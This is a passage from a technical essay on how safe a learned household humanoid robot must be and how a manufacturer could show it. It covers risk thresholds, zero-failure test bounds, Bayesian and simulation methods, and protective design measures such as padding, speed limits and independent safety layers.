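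A robot probably has to compare well with humans on safety as a minimum requirement, whichever humans the manufacturer picks. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes this argument about cars, and adds that a software update could undo a car's safety advantage over human drivers. For laundry, the human benchmark may be so strict that a robot that met it would also satisfy most of the other rules.

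### What delay costs, and who pays

A strict criterion delays the release, and people can die because of the delay. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) uses a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves to compare early and late introduction of self-driving cars in the US. In one pair of scenarios, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, or nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040. By 2070, the early cars have saved about 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 possible futures that Kalra and Groves examined, and in the near term in most of them.

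The result depends partly on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. Waymo's later record suggests that mass sales may not be necessary for this, since with only about 4,000 cars the company reports results around the level that RAND called nearly perfect. So a small, careful release may provide much of the learning, though it cannot save many lives while it stays small. Kalra also warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and thought the best threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband ran a robotics start-up at the time. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the research.)

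The best reply to the argument from delay is that a robot may endanger different people from those it saves. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen warn that risk can shift from one group to another even as total risk falls. Their other paper gives a possible example, in which 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. This is weak evidence of higher risk per trip, because the district is also one of the busiest for emergency crews, but it shows how a citywide average could hide a local problem.

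The same thing could happen in homes. Suppose 500 of the fleet's owners are frail, each has a 1 in 500 chance a year of a fatal fall while doing chores, and the robot halves that chance. It would save 0.5 lives a year. If it also killed 0.5 toddlers a year, total deaths would not change, but the risk would have moved from adults who chose the robot to children who did not. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that decisions about road users' exposure to risk should consider their vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. By that standard the exchange is bad. It is also avoidable, since few frail people who live alone have a toddler in the house.

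### Many deaths at once

Some regulators give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. HSE proposes that the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if it is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements.

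In an earlier example, the fleet had a 1% chance each year of a shared fault that causes 50 severe events within days, which is 50 times HSE's limit. The limit is meant for a single event at a major industrial site, so it doesn't quite fit 50 deaths in 50 homes. But if one overnight update caused them all, the public would probably see them as a single disaster.

Another approach is to count *N* deaths in one accident as *N* raised to a power above 1. With a power of 1.2, 50 deaths at once count as about 109. The argument is that a disaster does damage beyond the deaths, such as a loss of trust in the regulator and in similar products. The reaction can be strong even when few people die. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run such activities, although the historic risk was low.

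The argument against giving disasters extra weight is that each of the 50 families loses just as much as a family whose child died in a separate accident. Extra weight also takes money away from preventing ordinary accidents, which may kill more people in total. In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE noted that recent research had questioned explicit mathematical weights, and told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead.

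For the household robot, it seems better to leave the weights out and set a separate limit on shared faults. Nobody can estimate the chance of a bad update very well, and a small error in that estimate could matter far more than the choice between a power of 1 and 1.2.

### When nobody knows the probability

All these rules need an estimate of how likely the severe event is, and for a new learned policy the estimate may be little better than a guess. HSE deals with such uncertainty by working from credible scenarios. Its officials assume something like the most likely worst case when the uncertainty is moderate, and the worst possible case when it is great. They are more cautious still if the harm would be irreversible. They do not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none, although they give some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing.

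Ordinary expected harm already includes some of this caution. Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the true rate is one severe event per billion robot-hours, but think there is a 10% chance that it is one per million. The average is

0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1 per 10 million robot-hours.

This is 100 times the rate they think most likely, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong. A manufacturer that plans around the most likely rate would expect one death every 200 years, when it should expect one every two years.

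Critics of precaution can fairly say that someone can always imagine a worse scenario, so a rule that sets no limit on which scenarios count would block every new machine. Delaying a release also has uncertain harms. If waiting would bring no further evidence, the manufacturer has to decide using the evidence it has.

### Published targets

Few published targets exist for learned robots. The best known is in a footnote to the EU's 2022 regulation, which suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing automated driving systems to market. This figure is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

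*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026, mainly for cars that park themselves, but did not change the footnote. The amendment is part of a plan to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of such car. With more cars on the road, the same hourly target allows more deaths.

The target is also less strict than it appears. In its guidance, JRC, the European Commission's research centre, acknowledges that the underlying data do not reflect competent and careful driving or the latest technology. JRC suggests that manufacturers may consider people's low tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles, and that raising the standard over time may be good practice. In its feedback on the draft regulation, ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, asked for recent accident data from the area and service in question. It warned that old national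 totals could lower safety, for instance if manufacturers used them for self-parking cars.

He et al. list three thresholds. Besides the aircraft figure of one in a billion flight hours, they give a crash rate for self-driving cars of 5 in 10 million "per population", which half of survey respondents found acceptable, and a failure rate for robots that handle objects of one in 10,000 items. The object-handling rate is too high to use for severe events. If the household fleet handled one item in each of its 20 million tasks a year, it would allow 2,000 failures a year, which is acceptable for dropped socks but not for severe harms. The survey figure has no stated time period, but in the table it is taken as deaths per person per year.

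| Target or comparison | Deaths per billion robot-hours | Deaths a year in the fleet of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for the public | 300 | 1.5 |
| EU's indicative figure for automated driving | 100 | 0.5 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 3 | 0.015 |
| Gas in Britain in the late 1990s | 2 | 0.01 |
| Survey threshold in He and colleagues | 1.5 | 0.0075 |
| Aircraft figure | 1 | 0.005 |

The strictest and loosest figures in the table differ by a factor of 300. This is partly because the aircraft figure applies to each type of catastrophic failure, while the others apply to a total. But the household robot clearly belongs near the bottom of the table, because the figures at the top are for activities that society depends on and that are hard to make safe, such as road transport.

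Waymo's approval paper gives no targets. In it, Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but should first work out which measures to use. That order is sensible, though a company could still publish a provisional figure, as the EU did.

### A criterion for the household robot

The manufacturer can combine several of these rules, as HSE does. It could reasonably start by capping the risk to the person in most danger, the toddler. At an illustrative rate of one severe event in 100 million robot-hours, a toddler who lives with the robot would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying each year. HSE advises against building most new housing near a hazardous site if the yearly risk is higher than that, and applies different criteria to places such as schools, where people are more vulnerable. It does not object on safety grounds if the risk is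 below 1 in a million.

A one-in-a-million limit on the risk of severe harm seems right for a toddler, who cannot consent and gains almost nothing from the robot. In homes with toddlers, this limit allows one severe event per billion robot-hours. Without protection, the robot's falls would cause about 2.2 severe events per million robot-hours, so the controlled descent could fail at most once in 2,200 falls, which requires SIL 3. A bedridden adult who chooses the robot and depends on it could reasonably accept a higher risk, perhaps 1 in 100,000, as long as nobody else in the home is exposed to that higher risk.

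The ceiling has to cover all the robot's hazards together. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require engineers to work out the total risk, whereas UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, highly recommends it. If the manufacturer allowed one death per billion robot-hours for each of five hazards, the toddler's risk would be five times the ceiling. JRC warns that simply adding up residual risks can also lead to wrong conclusions, so the manufacturer should check for overlaps and shared causes before relying on the total.

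Below the ceiling, the manufacturer would still install any protection whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. It would also need a limit for the whole fleet. If it tolerated one death in ten years, 5,000 robots could have up to two severe events per 100 million robot-hours, but a million robots could have only one per 10 billion. A fixed limit may be too strict for a popular product, since the benefits also grow with sales. The manufacturer could instead set the limit for a certain number of robots and agree to review it before selling more.

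## What tests can show about events that never occurred in them

The manufacturer now has target limits, and its evidence is one test year of 876,000 robot-hours without a severe event. Such a record rules out high rates of severe events but not low ones, and a short calculation gives the boundary between them.

### The zero-event bound

Suppose that severe events occur at a constant rate of r per robot-hour, independently of each other. The chance of getting through one hour without a severe event is 1 − r, so the chance of getting through n hours is

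(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn).

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

upper bound ≈ 3/n.

For the test year, the formula gives the bound used so far, 3.4 severe events per million robot-hours. That is 11 times HSE's limit for the public and over 1,000 times the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. Solving the formula for hours gives the number of hours without a severe event that each target requires.

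| Target | Severe events allowed | Clean robot-hours needed | Time for 100 robots running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for the public | 3 per 10 million hours | 10 million | 11 years |
| EU's indicative figure for automated driving | 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 3 per billion hours | 1 billion | 1,100 years |
| Ceiling for a toddler in the worked example | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion, all in homes with toddlers | 3,400 years |

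Accepting a lower confidence level does not help much. At 50% confidence the bound is 0.7/n, which for the test year is still 2.6 times HSE's limit for the public.

A robot also has to be much safer than the EU figure requires to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate of severe events equaled that figure, it would have a 5% chance of completing 30 million hours without one. If it were ten times safer, the chance would be 74%. A single severe event during testing would raise the requirement from 30 million hours to about 47 million.

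Some familiar formulas, such as the normal approximation, fail when there are no events to count. The normal approximation takes the uncertainty in a count to be roughly its square root, so it gives a count of zero no uncertainty, as if the robot were perfect. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limits to decide whether to accept a learned policy from a supplier who won't reveal how it works.

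How much a test without failures can show depends on the number of trials. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, compare 10 safe landings out of 10 with 200 out of 200. Both success rates are 100%, but the first is consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, and the second with one as high as 1.5%. Robotics papers often omit the number of trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found the number of trials behind a reported rate in only 70 of the papers.

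### What 100 clean trials are worth

Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) encountered the same limit on a smaller scale in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*. They had AI coding agents write programs for a simulated two-armed robot to do tasks such as stacking bowls. They froze each finished program and tested it on 100 new table layouts. To pass, a program needed at least 95 successes and no safety aborts. The simulator recorded an abort when, for example, the robot pushed an object out of the workspace or dropped it off the table.

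The main agent made 20 attempts, and 12 of the resulting programs had at least 95 successes. Five of those 12 had no failures other than aborts, with one to four aborts each.

Zero aborts in 100 trials allows a true abort rate of up to 3.6%, so the programs with no aborts were not shown to be safe. (The 3/n rule gives 3.0%. Bai and colleagues used a two-sided interval, which has a slightly higher upper limit.) A program with a true abort rate of 1% passes a zero-abort rule 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. One of the seven programs that passed aborted later, when the researchers reused it on new layouts.

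The exam could also be unfair. The researchers ran four of the failed programs on 300 more layouts each. One program that had failed because of a single abort never aborted in the 300 new runs. Another, which had aborted twice in the exam, aborted 11 times.

The same arithmetic applies to severe events, though an abort in a simulator is far less serious. A household robot that caused one severe event per million robot-hours would have a 42% chance of completing a test year without one. That rate would be ten times the EU figure and 1,000 times the ceiling for toddlers.

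### The original arguments

The difficulty is much older than learned robots. In 1993, two papers explained why testing could not establish the failure rates that authorities required of aircraft software and other critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

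They then asked whether fixing bugs would shorten the wait. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on an input had fallen from 98% after its first fix to 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But the testers would have to show that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing, or 876,000 hours, the same total as the household manufacturer's test year, would probably reveal no joint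 failure. The testers might then assume independence and calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports failure data from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Later improvements in reliability take proportionally more testing because testers find the frequent faults first and the rare ones remain.

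Some of those faults are very rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. The test year, with its 100 years of running, would have about a 2% chance of revealing any one such fault. If the household robot had 100 of them, they would cause about 11 errors a year across the fleet of 5,000.

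The programs in Bai and colleagues' study followed a similar pattern. In one attempt, an agent that could see every abort on 128 practice layouts reduced them from 36 to four, but the final program still aborted five times in its exam.

The best-known figures for self-driving cars come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report in which Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the simplest case, in which 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a bound that follows from the 3/n rule.

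Showing that cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes much more driving, about 5 billion miles according to RAND. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer cars about 44, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all used the normal approximation for such estimates, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism is fair, but an exact method would still require an enormous distance.

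When RAND published its report, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo alone has since driven about 200 times as many without a human driver. But it drove most of them while running a taxi service, so they don't contradict Kalra and Paddock's main point that a company could not collect such evidence before releasing its cars to the public.

Some engineers conclude from the limit that failure probabilities for design faults should be dropped altogether, while others cite it to defend standards that require good practice but no demonstrated failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject both positions in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They argue that choosing between two sets of practices means asking which would make accidents less frequent, which is a question about probability. They also deny having set a universal numerical limit, since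 what a developer can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Correlated trials and unfamiliar homes

Even 30 million hours without a severe harm might be weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies, because the formula treats every hour as an independent trial. A robot that spends a year in one home encounters the same stairs and rug thousands of times. If it handles them safely in the first month, the other eleven months add little evidence.

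Suppose each of the 100 test robots had its own home, and 1% of all homes have some feature that makes the robot dangerous, such as a mirrored door that confuses its cameras. The chance that none of the 100 homes has this feature is 37%, however long the robots run. For hazards of this kind, the manufacturer has 100 trials, not 876,000. A clean result is then consistent with up to 3% of homes being dangerous, or 150 of the 5,000 in the fleet.

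Researchers can avoid most dependence between test runs in a simulator. GS and colleagues reset theirs to a fresh random state and draw new sensor and motor disturbances before every run, so that no run affects the next. A home isn't reset between runs, and a toy left on the stairs may be there all week. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out how much confidence remains when an assessor doubts that a self-driving car's successive miles are independent, but the assessor still has to judge how strong that doubt should be.

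The test homes may also differ from the customers' homes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Jiang and Yang define a controller's reliability only for a stated mix of conditions. If the wind in service is stronger than in the tests, the reliability figure from the tests no longer applies.

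For the household robot, the most important difference is who lives there. If one test home in ten had a toddler, as in the fleet, only 87,600 of the test hours would come from homes with toddlers. The upper bound for those homes would be 34 severe events per million robot-hours, which is 34,000 times the ceiling for toddlers. The manufacturer could tighten the bound tenfold by placing every test robot with a family that has a toddler, but that would expose more toddlers to the risk of death that the test is meant to measure.

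### Adding what the engineers already know

The 3/n rule uses only the test hours. Engineers usually also know something about the failure rate from component tests, earlier models and design reviews. They can include this knowledge by using Bayesian statistics. They express their initial belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the test results.

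Littlewood and Strigini (1993) first consider an observer with no useful prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's chance of seeing no failure in the next t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is therefore one half. The household fleet runs for 5 million hours a year, so after a failure-free test year of 0.876 million hours, its chance of a first year without a severe event would be 0.876/5.876, or 15%.

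For most products, it is too pessimistic to assume that nothing is known about safety before testing. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a system-safety mailing list, makes this objection to Kalra and Paddock. Nobody would develop a self-driving car without taking many precautions, so the realistic question is how much test driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

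The danger is that engineers choose a prior that gives the answer they want. Conservative Bayesian methods reduce that danger by asking for less. Suppose the engineers are willing to say only that they are 90% confident the rate is no higher than one severe event per billion robot-hours. The method then assumes whatever is least favourable about everything they left unsaid. If the robot is good, its rate is exactly one per billion. If it is bad, its rate is only just above the target, where a test is least likely to expose it. After n clean hours, the confidence that the robot meets the target is at least

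c × e^(−gn) / [c × e^(−gn) + (1 − c) × e^(−bn)],

where c is the initial confidence, g is the good rate and b is the target rate.

If the target were the EU figure, the manufacturer would reach 95% confidence after about 7.5 million clean hours instead of 30 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the same effect for self-driving cars. High initial confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount if all the tests use the same version of the software.

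The benefit depends almost entirely on how confident the engineers were before testing. If they began with 50% confidence, they would again need nearly 30 million hours. If they began with 90%, the actual test year would raise their confidence only to 90.8%. After the same year, an observer who began with no knowledge would put the chance that the robot meets the EU figure at about 8%. Because the test results are the same in both cases, whoever approves the robot would mostly be deciding whether to believe the engineers' initial 90%.

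Jiang and Yang's rule approves a controller if the probability that it is reliable enough exceeds one threshold, rejects it if that probability falls below a second, and otherwise calls for more tests. With a rejection threshold of 10%, the ignorant observer would reject the household robot even though nothing had gone wrong, while the confident engineers might be close to approving it.

A 90% prior is hard to justify from a company's record alone. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the manufacturer would need eight earlier products of the same kind, each with a demonstrated rate below one per billion hours, and no maker of household humanoids has even one.

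### Simulating the dangerous cases more often

Engineers can simulate millions of hours of robot operation cheaply, and most of those hours need not be uneventful. In importance sampling, they make dangerous situations more common, then correct for this when they calculate the rate of harm. If they make a situation 1,000 times as common, each result from it counts for one thousandth as much.

Suppose a toddler grabs the robot's leg while it is carrying something once in 100,000 robot-hours. Engineers simulate the grab 5,000 times, and the robot falls on the toddler in 50 of them, or 1%. The estimated rate from this cause is

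1/100,000 × 0.01 = 1 per 10 million robot-hours.

Ordinary simulation would need about 500 million robot-hours to produce 50 such falls. He and colleagues also list splitting, which divides the path to an accident into stages. Engineers estimate how often a stumble becomes a loss of balance, run many simulations from that point to estimate how often the robot then falls, and multiply the two probabilities.

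Both methods require a realistic simulator and correct frequencies. If toddlers grab the robot's leg ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true rate of accidents caused by grabbing is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error. If the simulated toddler never climbs on the robot's back, the estimated rate of accidents caused by climbing is zero. These methods typically fail in this way, by giving a precise estimate that omits the accident that eventually happens.

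Oversampling can also backfire when engineers misjudge which situations are dangerous. Making some situations more common in the tests makes others rarer, and a failure in one of the rarer situations then has a very large weight. The estimate may look low and stable for a long time, then increase many times over after one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing lets developers run far more tests. They think the doubt then shifts to other questions, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that judges each result does so correctly. For the household robot, that program has to determine from a simulated impact whether a child would have died.

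### Extrapolating from near misses

Real-world near misses are more common than accidents. Traffic engineers, for example, measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. A gap of two seconds is harmless, half a second is a near miss, and zero is a crash. Extreme-value theory describes how the largest or smallest values in a long series behave, so engineers can fit a curve to the shortest gaps and extend it to zero to estimate how often crashes occur.

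The household manufacturer could do the same with the distance between the robot's moving arm and a child's head. Suppose the test year produced these counts:

| Closest distance to the head | Times in the test year |
|---|---|
| Under 40 cm | 1,000 |
| Under 30 cm | 100 |
| Under 20 cm | 10 |

The count falls by a factor of ten for every 10 cm closer to the head. If this trend continued, an arm would come within 10 cm of a child's head once a year and touch one once every ten years, or about once in 9 million robot-hours. The manufacturer would then have an estimate close to the EU figure, based on data from a year in which no arm touched a child's head.

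The estimate is sensitive to the slope. If the count fell only by a factor of five at each of the last two steps, contact would be four times as frequent as estimated. With only ten events under 20 cm, the data can hardly distinguish between the two slopes. He and his colleagues add that the mathematical assumptions may not hold in most practical cases, and that errors in fitting the curve increase the uncertainty.

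A worse problem is that near misses and accidents may have different causes. Most of the near misses in the table probably occurred while the robot had detected the child and was steering its arm around them. The blow that kills a child may come when the robot has not recognised the child, perhaps because of a costume or a blanket. In that case the arm does not slow down as it gets closer, so a curve fitted to successful avoidance does not apply. The curve can also overestimate the risk, since a robot that hands a child a cup has to come close and may do so safely.

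Near misses are useful for finding hazards and for noticing that a new policy behaves worse than the old one. The manufacturer would need to show that its near misses develop the same way accidents would before using them as evidence of the accident rate.

### Proving that the rate is below a limit

He and colleagues want developers to prove that the residual risk is below a fixed threshold. They consider it unrealistic to prove that a complex robot is safe in every situation, so they divide situations into two groups. Engineers prove mathematically that no accident can occur in the first group, then estimate the risk in the second by sampling and add an allowance for error.

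The household robot offers a simple example of the first group. A robot 1.6 metres tall cannot topple onto someone lying 3 metres away, so the engineers could leave out such cases and concentrate their simulations on people it could fall on.

For the remaining situations, the proof requires that

simulated rate + sampling error + robot error + environment error < threshold.

Sampling error comes from running a limited number of simulations. Robot error comes from differences between how the simulated robot and the real one behave, and environment error comes from differences between simulated and real homes.

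Suppose the threshold is the EU figure, 100 severe events per billion robot-hours. If the simulated rate is 20 and the sampling error is at most 10, the other two errors together must be below 70. More computing can shrink the sampling error but not the other two. He et al. suggest comparing simulated and real behaviour and refining the simulator wherever they differ, but acknowledge that these errors are difficult to calculate. Real trials of ordinary behaviour could quickly reveal a large difference. However, the manufacturer would need about as many real hours as the simulation was supposed to save to show directly that the difference in severe events is below 70 per billion hours.

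One of the statistical proof methods that He and colleagues describe gives a confidence of 1 − (1 − ε)^N that the failure rate is below ε if N independent samples contain no failure. For 95% confidence and a rate of one in 10 million, N is about 30 million, the same number as before, so calling the result a proof doesn't reduce the number of samples needed. The proof is valid for the simulated robot, where 30 million samples may be feasible.

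Engineers can also build a simplified mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings and prove an upper limit on the risk of harm in that model. A model that covers everything a home might contain has to classify many harmless situations as dangerous, so the proven limit may be too high to be useful.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) identify two weaknesses in proofs. A proof may contain a mistake, though better tools can make this much less likely. The formal description of the system and its environment that the proof relies on may also be wrong. For example, if the description assumes that people are standing or sitting, even a correct proof does not show that the robot is safe around a baby on the floor.

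### When the argument itself may be wrong

A safety argument might use several of these methods and conclude that the robot causes one severe event per billion robot-hours. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure holds only if the argument is sound. The theory, the model or the calculation could contain an error. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed).

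Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the true rate would then be one severe event per million robot-hours. In events per billion robot-hours, the overall rate is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 11.

This is 11 times the figure in the argument, and the 1% chance of a flaw accounts for about 90% of it. Even if a flaw meant only one severe event in 10 million robot-hours, that 1% chance would contribute as much as the rest of the argument.

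Ord and colleagues' test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ of a black-hole disaster there. A mistake in reaching such a number is far more likely than the disaster it describes, so the number is of little use for judging the actual risk.

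A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, and the size of the correction for a possible flaw depends on how dangerous the robot would be if the argument were wrong. These points weaken the objection that this reasoning could inflate any estimate because nobody can rule out an unknown error. Tests are a good check for gross errors, even though they cannot confirm a rate of one severe event per billion hours. A robot with one severe event per million hours has a 42% chance of a clean test year, so a clean year reduces the chance of such a flaw from 1% to about 0.4%, and the overall estimated rate from 11 to about 5 per billion hours. After 2.3 million clean hours, the chance of the flaw would be about 0.1%. Tests help much less with a flaw that raises the rate to one per 10 million hours, because such a robot would have a 92% chance of passing the test year.

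A second argument also helps if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, would both be wrong once in 10,000 cases. If both rely on the same simulator, the chance that both are wrong may remain close to 1%.

When nobody can say how bad things would be if an assumption failed, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest assuming that the system then always fails. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, also include doubt about a claim in the calculation, because certainty about safety is rarely possible. To protect toddlers, the household robot's controlled descent must fail no more than once in 2,200 falls, which is SIL 3. If the engineers are 99% sure that it meets this limit, and assume that it never works if they are wrong,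 its chance of failure is about 1 in 96, which is only SIL 1.

The manufacturer can reduce this doubt by making robots fall on purpose. By the 3/n rule, 6,600 deliberate falls without a failure would show a failure rate of at most one in 2,200 falls, as long as the falls resemble those that happen in homes. With 100 robots, that is 66 falls each.

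## Protective measures that do not depend on the learned policy

A test fleet of 100 robots could complete 6,600 deliberate falls in a few weeks, but it would need 3,400 years to complete 3 billion clean robot-hours in homes with toddlers. Designers therefore often work on limiting the consequences of the policy's mistakes instead of proving its failure rate. They reduce the severity of the harm or increase controllability so that a person or another part of the machine can still prevent the injury.

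These measures are also more likely than test results to remain valid after an update. Retraining a policy casts doubt on the test hours logged with the old version, but it does not change the robot's weight.

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine design, ranks protective measures. Designers first make the machine itself less dangerous, then add guards and protective devices, and use warnings only for the risk that remains. The order reflects how much has to go right for each measure to work. Making a robot light reduces the danger without relying on anything else to work, and a barrier only has to stay closed. A safety function has to detect the danger and act within a fraction of a second, while a warning depends on someone noticing it and getting out of the way.

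### Less mass, speed and force

The surest protection against toppling is a stable shape, such as a broad wheeled base, that keeps the robot upright even with its power off. A robot on such a base can't climb stairs, however. The manufacturer in the worked example chose legs, so it has to make its robot's falls less harmful.

In the earlier estimate, the 60 kg robot hits a toddler's head at about 2.6 metres per second. The table shows how the impact energy changes with the robot's mass and speed.

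| Design | Energy if the head can move freely | Energy if a wall stops the head |
|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 9.1 joules | 130 joules |
| Half the mass | 8.5 joules | 65 joules |
| Half the speed at impact | 2.3 joules | 33 joules |

When a robot falls on a child, slowing the fall helps more than making the robot lighter. If the child's head can move, halving the robot's mass hardly helps, because even the lighter robot is much heavier than the head and pushes it away at nearly the same speed. Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter, whether or not the head can move.

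Limiting a robot's walking speed reduces the harm from collisions but does not slow its falls. China's new national standards recommend that humanoids move at no more than 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). At that speed the household robot has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 68 at 1.5 metres per second, so it would do much less harm by walking into someone. But gravity determines how fast it topples, even from a standstill. A shorter robot would help more. In the example, a robot less than about 1.1 metres tall would not reach the toddler's head as it fell.

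Padding also reduces the severity of an impact whatever the policy does. The impact in the earlier example, 80 times gravity for 10 milliseconds, had a head injury criterion of about 572. A pad that doubled the stopping distance would halve the acceleration and double the duration. Calculated over the full 20 milliseconds, the criterion would be about 200, well below even the crash-test limit of 390 for a one-year-old.

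*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work on physical safety emphasises soft and yielding parts, collision avoidance and fault-tolerant control. Collision avoidance and fault-tolerant control depend on software, as does a speed limit that a computer enforces, but a motor too weak to swing the arm hard does not.

Making a robot weak also makes it less useful. Digit 5 can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg and weighs 129 kg, so its maker has to rely more on the measures further down the list for protection.

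### Keeping people and the robot apart

A barrier is the next best protection because it works without having to detect people. Agility Robotics added an onboard safety computer and a controlled stop to its Digit robots, but still put every Digit it deployed behind a barrier because it judged that these features could not guarantee the safety of people nearby.

In a home, scheduling can separate a robot from toddlers, as a fence would. With toddlers in range for 40 minutes a day, falls would cause about 1.1 severe events a year across the fleet. If the robots worked almost entirely while the children were asleep or out, reducing exposure to two minutes a day, the fleet would have about one such event every 18 years. The manufacturer could do this without changing the policy, but parents probably want the most help while their toddlers are awake.

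The separation also must not depend on the policy. A list of forbidden rooms does not work if the robot is wrong about where it is, and a closed door may not stop a robot that can open doors. A timer that keeps the leg motors off while the robot is in its dock would be more dependable.

### What an independent layer is worth

When people and the robot have to share a room, a safety function can act as a second layer behind the policy. The test year left an upper bound of 3.4 severe events per million robot-hours. With an independent layer that fails once in 100 dangerous situations, the bound becomes

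3.4 per million × 1/100 = 3.4 per 100 million robot-hours.

By the 3/n rule, about 300 staged emergencies without a failure would support the layer's claimed failure rate of one in 100. Without the layer, the manufacturer would need about 88 million incident-free robot-hours to reach the same bound, which would take 100 robots about a century of continuous operation.

This multiplication is valid only if the test robots ran without the layer. If the layer was switched on, the clean year already includes its effect, so multiplying would count it twice. In that case, the manufacturer should look at how often the layer had to act, which the robots can log.

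Independence is harder to establish. A toddler who clings to the robot's leg may pull it off balance and also stop the leg from folding, so the same child causes the fall and disables the controlled descent. If a share *c* of dangerous situations defeats both the policy and the layer, and the layer fails in a share *p* of the others, the bound is

3.4 per million × [c + (1 − c) × p].

| Situations that defeat both | Layer's failure rate in other situations | Upper bound per 100 million robot-hours |
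|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 6.8 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |

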